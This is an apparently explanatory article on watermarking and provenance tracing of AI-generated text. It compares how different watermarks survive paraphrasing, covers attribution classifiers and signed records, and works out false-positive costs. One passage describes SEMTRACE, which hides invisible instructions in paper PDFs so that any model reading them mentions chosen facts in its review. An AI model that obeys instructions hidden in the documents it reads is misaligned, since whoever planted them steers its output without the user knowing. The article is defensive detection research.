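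To detect the watermark, a program converts the text into bits and looks for the alignment with the secret sequence that has the lowest penalty. Skipping a sentence adds eight points to the penalty, and each mismatched bit adds one. The program also tries merging each pair of neighbouring sentences and splitting each sentence in half, in case this restores the original structure.

The table shows how often detectors flagged 500 book-like texts generated by OPT-1.3B, an old and small model, with thresholds set to flag 5% of human texts. Pegasus paraphrases one sentence at a time, while GPT-3.5 rewrites the whole text.

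| Watermark | No paraphrase | One paraphrase by Pegasus | One paraphrase by GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green-list | 100% | 2% | 0% |
| SynthID, which Google uses in Gemini | 100% | 26% | 1% |
| SemStamp | 91% | 71% | 22% |
| PMark | 97% | 86% | 33% |
| AliMark | 100% | 96% | 67% |

PMark, SemStamp and AliMark work on sentences, and all three did better than the two methods that work on tokens. AliMark's advantage was greatest on GPT-3.5 paraphrases, as expected from its design. On web texts, however, it detected only 52% after a GPT-3.5 paraphrase, and 36% when the threshold allowed only 1% false positives.

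Writing 64 candidates for each sentence takes a lot of compute, but with only eight candidates, detection of the book texts after a GPT-3.5 paraphrase fell to 30%. A watermark in the meaning and a hidden message that has to survive paraphrasing also both require some freedom over what to write.

Li and colleagues tested AliMark only on text paraphrased once, so its performance in a chain is unknown. AliMark would probably last longer under faithful paraphrasing than under repeated summarizing, which deletes whole sentences.

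### What finding a watermark proves

Watermarks work well for identifying which model wrote a text. Xue and colleagues put separate OpenMark watermarks into three models. Each watermark's detector flagged 91 to 92% of its own model's texts but only 0.4 to 1.3% of the other two models' texts. In a separate test, a classifier trained to distinguish Llama-3-8B's text from human text had mostly learned to recognize machine writing in general, and it attributed 60 to 80% of other models' texts to Llama.

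A watermark identifies the model that chose the words, which may have contributed none of the content. In *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?*, Fernandez, Sander and colleagues (2025) had models add a watermark while rephrasing existing text. This worked well on books and Wikipedia articles but poorly on code, which can be reworded in fewer ways because it must still run. If a journalist had such a model polish an article, the result would carry the watermark even though the journalist had done all the reporting. If several watermarking models rewrote a text in turn, the last one's watermark should be the strongest, as with its other traits.

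Finding a watermark doesn't prove that the text is unaltered. In the 200-token example, replacing one word affects at most two green tokens and lowers $z$ from 5.7 to no less than 5.4, even if the edit changes "approved" to "rejected". A watermark that survives edits can make an altered statement look like the model's own.

*Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that puts two watermarks into the same text to reveal later changes. The durable watermark's token lists depend only on the previous token, so an edit does little damage to it. The fragile watermark's lists depend on all the preceding text, so an edit near the beginning disrupts the watermark in everything after it. If the detector finds both watermarks, the text is probably intact, but if it finds only the durable one, someone has probably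 changed the text. The method's detection rate for tampering was more than 66 percentage points higher than that of the best single watermark in the comparison.

The fragile watermark can't distinguish a harmless edit from a harmful one, so a faithful paraphrase would also count as tampering if enough of the durable watermark survived for the detector to recognize the text.

### Which document supplied the facts

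A document's owner can influence which facts other texts take from it, then use that selection to show that a text draws on the document. *SEMTRACE* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to scientific papers under review, in case a reviewer gives one to a language model. It takes 24 facts from the paper, preferring ones that reviews rarely mention, and groups them into 12 pairs. A secret code selects one fact from each pair. The PDF contains invisible instructions for any model that reads it to mention the selected facts in its review without changing its judgment of the paper.

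The detector is a model that predicts whether one text implies another. For each pair of facts, it checks which one the review supports, and skips the pair if the result is unclear. It scores a review only if at least eight pairs give clear results. If a review mentioned one fact at random from each of eight pairs, the chance that all eight would match the code is 1 in 256.

| | ICML 2023 papers | ICLR 2024 papers |
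|---|---|---|
| Clear answers, review of an unmarked copy | 1.5 of 12 | 1.3 of 12 |
| Clear answers, review of a marked copy | 10.8 of 12 | 10.8 of 12 |
| Clear answers after one paraphrase | 9.1 of 12 | 9.5 of 12 |
| Reviews detected before paraphrasing | 100% | 98% |
| Reviews detected after one paraphrase | 68% | 92% |

At least 98% of the clear answers still matched the code after paraphrasing. The paraphrases therefore mostly dropped or blurred facts instead of swapping them for the other fact in the pair, and the reviews that escaped detection probably had too few clear answers left. A summary would be a harder test because, if it kept a third of the facts, as the Riverside chains did, only about four of the twelve would remain.

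These results are preliminary. The paper doesn't state how many manuscripts it used, but its rates and averages are nearly all multiples of 0.02, which would fit 50 reviews per conference, or ten papers with five reviews each. If so, a few papers could account for the difference between 68% and 92%. More reviews remained detectable (98% and 94%) when the paraphrasing model was told that the review might contain a watermark, which also suggests that chance or small differences in the prompt affected the results.

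The method relies on a benign prompt injection, so it fails if the model never receives the hidden text or doesn't follow its instructions. It also can't identify which model wrote the review. To check a review, the owner needs the fact pairs and the code for that copy of the paper.

### Who counts as the author

Most texts have no watermark, so the remaining evidence of who wrote them is their style and content. In *A Ship of Theseus*, Tripto, Venkatraman and colleagues (2023) paraphrased texts by people and six language models three times in a row. A classifier trained on unparaphrased texts then had to label each text as human or as the work of one of the six models.

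The classifier's F1 score for identifying the original author, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.77 on the original texts. It fell to 0.33 after one paraphrase by ChatGPT, 0.31 after two and 0.29 after three. Guessing would score about 0.14, so a little evidence of the original author remained.

Whether this counts as failure depends on who counts as the author. On news articles, the score fell from 0.72 to 0.26 after one ChatGPT paraphrase when the original author was treated as the correct answer. When ChatGPT was treated as the correct answer, the score fell only to 0.65 after one paraphrase and was 0.66 after three paraphrases. The classifier was mostly recognizing ChatGPT's style. Tripto and colleagues argue that how to define authorship depends on the purpose. A school may want to know whether a student did the thinking, while a company filtering its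 training data may want to know whether a model chose the words.

A simpler classifier that counted words and phrases scored lowest on the originals (0.61) but highest on ChatGPT's paraphrases (0.35 after the first paraphrase). It probably relied more on subject matter, which paraphrasing preserves better than style. But subject matter can identify an author only if the other candidates don't write about the same topic.

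Shahriar, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2025), in *The Erosion of LLM Signatures*, asked whether a model's ideas remain recognizable after their wording changes. They took 846 computer science papers from 2017 to 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and had models propose solutions to the same research problems. In stage 1, a model summarized each human and machine idea in three paragraphs. The next four stages rewrote each text in different ways, including a plain-language version, a short summary and a detailed technical paraphrase. The table gives the average F1 score of 12 classifiers, where 50 is roughly chance.

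| Stage | Classifiers trained on the same stage | Classifiers trained on all stages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87 | 81 |
| 2 | 73 | 72 |
| 3 | 65 | 66 |
| 4 | 61 | 62 |
| 5 | 58 | 60 |

The paper reports an average decline of 25.4%, measured in percentage points across both columns. The classifiers lost most of their advantage over chance. This happened even when they were trained on rewritten texts, so unfamiliar wording isn't the only cause. The decline was more gradual than in the ChatGPT chains, perhaps because the kind of rewriting changed at each stage. Plain-language versions caused the largest drop.

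The classifiers may have relied on vocabulary rather than ideas. Even a simple one reached 77% at stage 1, and words such as "adaptive", "hybrid" and "dynamically" were strong signs of machine-written text. A rewrite for non-experts can easily drop these words while keeping the idea. The study is therefore better evidence about models' typical vocabulary than about whether they have a recognizable way of thinking.

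### Records kept outside the text

Every mark described so far is lost if the next model doesn't pass on the words or facts that carry it. A record kept outside the text doesn't depend on what the model passes on, but someone has to create it and keep it linked to the text.

| Evidence | What a checker needs | What it can establish | Effect of a paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green-list watermark | The key and enough text | A marked model chose many of the words | Removes most of the signal |
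| Sentence watermark | The key and an embedding model | A marked model chose many of the sentences | Weakens the signal, especially if sentences split or merge |
| Factual signature | The fact pairs and the code | A model read the marked copy | Removes any facts it omits |
| Signed metadata | The signature and the signer's public key | The signer vouched for this exact text | Makes the signature invalid for the new text |
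| Stored original | An archive and permission to search it | A similar text existed earlier | Leaves facts and errors to compare |

To sign a text, software computes its hash and combines it with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the signature belongs to that exact text. Changing one comma changes the hash, so the signature won't match even a perfect paraphrase. The signature is also lost when someone copies only the words into a prompt, so its absence is weak evidence of where a text came from.

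Signatures can cover a rewriting chain if the software at each step signs a record containing the hashes of its input and output and the name of the model. A checker could then follow the records from a newsletter back to the journalist's article it was based on, even if the two share no sentences. The data processing inequality doesn't prevent this, because the records carry the information separately from the text. But a single step that makes no record breaks the link. A signature proves only who signed the record, so a dishonest signer could also claim to have written text that came from elsewhere.

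A publisher or model provider can also keep its original texts, so that a checker can compare a rewritten text directly with its suspected source. Shared errors are especially useful because an independent report is unlikely to contain the same ones. They can also persist: in Zeng's relays, a false name could last about as long as a true one. Quotes and speakers' names are less dependable because chains often drop them. An account number can also link two texts if the models copied it correctly.

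If the source is unknown, a program can search the archive for the document whose embedding is closest to that of the rewritten text. This can work even after many rewrites because the topic stays largely intact. But Zahn and Chana found that embeddings are poor at separating nearly identical documents. A search for the newsletter's source might therefore return every article about the Riverside vote, and a person or program would still have to compare their details.

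A larger archive is more likely to contain the source of a rewritten text, but searching it also produces more false matches. If an unrelated document has a one-in-a-million chance of being similar enough to count as a match, a search through ten million documents will produce about ten false matches. Archives of model outputs also contain private conversations, and only the companies that keep these archives can search them.

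### What a false positive costs

The effect of a 1% false-positive rate depends on how many of the texts are unmarked. Suppose a school checks 10,000 essays, of which 500 come from a watermarked model. The detector would wrongly flag about 95 of the other 9,500. The table combines these false positives with the detection rates for the earlier green-list method in the *OpenMarkX* test.

| What happened to the 500 essays | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flagged essays that are unmarked |
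|---|---|---|---|
| No paraphrase | 415 | 95 | 19% |
| One paraphrase | 125 | 95 | 43% |
| Three paraphrases | 60 | 95 | 61% |

After three paraphrases, most of the accusations would be false, even though the false-positive rate would be unchanged. The detector would also miss 440 of the 500 marked essays, so failing to detect a watermark is weak evidence that a model didn't write a text.

A stricter threshold reduces false accusations but misses more marked texts. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the same method detected 54% of unparaphrased texts instead of 83%. In the school example, it would correctly flag about 271 essays and wrongly flag about ten.

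Short texts need their own thresholds. One OpenMark detector, with a threshold set for 200-token texts, wrongly flagged 8% of human texts at 50 tokens and 22% at 25 tokens. After Xue and colleagues adjusted the threshold for each length, false positives fell to about 1% or less, but the detector found only 72% of marked texts at 50 tokens and 30% at 25.

Theoretical false-positive rates can be wrong because natural language favours and repeats some word combinations. To correct for this, Fernandez and colleagues counted each combination only once per text. They also tried 50 keys for each watermarking method on unmarked text, kept the key whose results best matched the theory, and checked the error rates on 1.5 million Wikipedia documents.

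Checking a text for many models' watermarks also raises the risk of a false positive. With 20 independent detectors, each with a false-positive rate of 1%, an unmarked text has an 18% chance of triggering at least one.

The school could wrongly flag fewer essays by also requiring a match in the model provider's archive. If 1% of innocent essays matched by chance, only about one of the 95 wrongly flagged essays would remain. This assumes that the two errors are independent, which may not be true for essays that follow a standard format. The provider would also have to keep the original text and let the school search for it.
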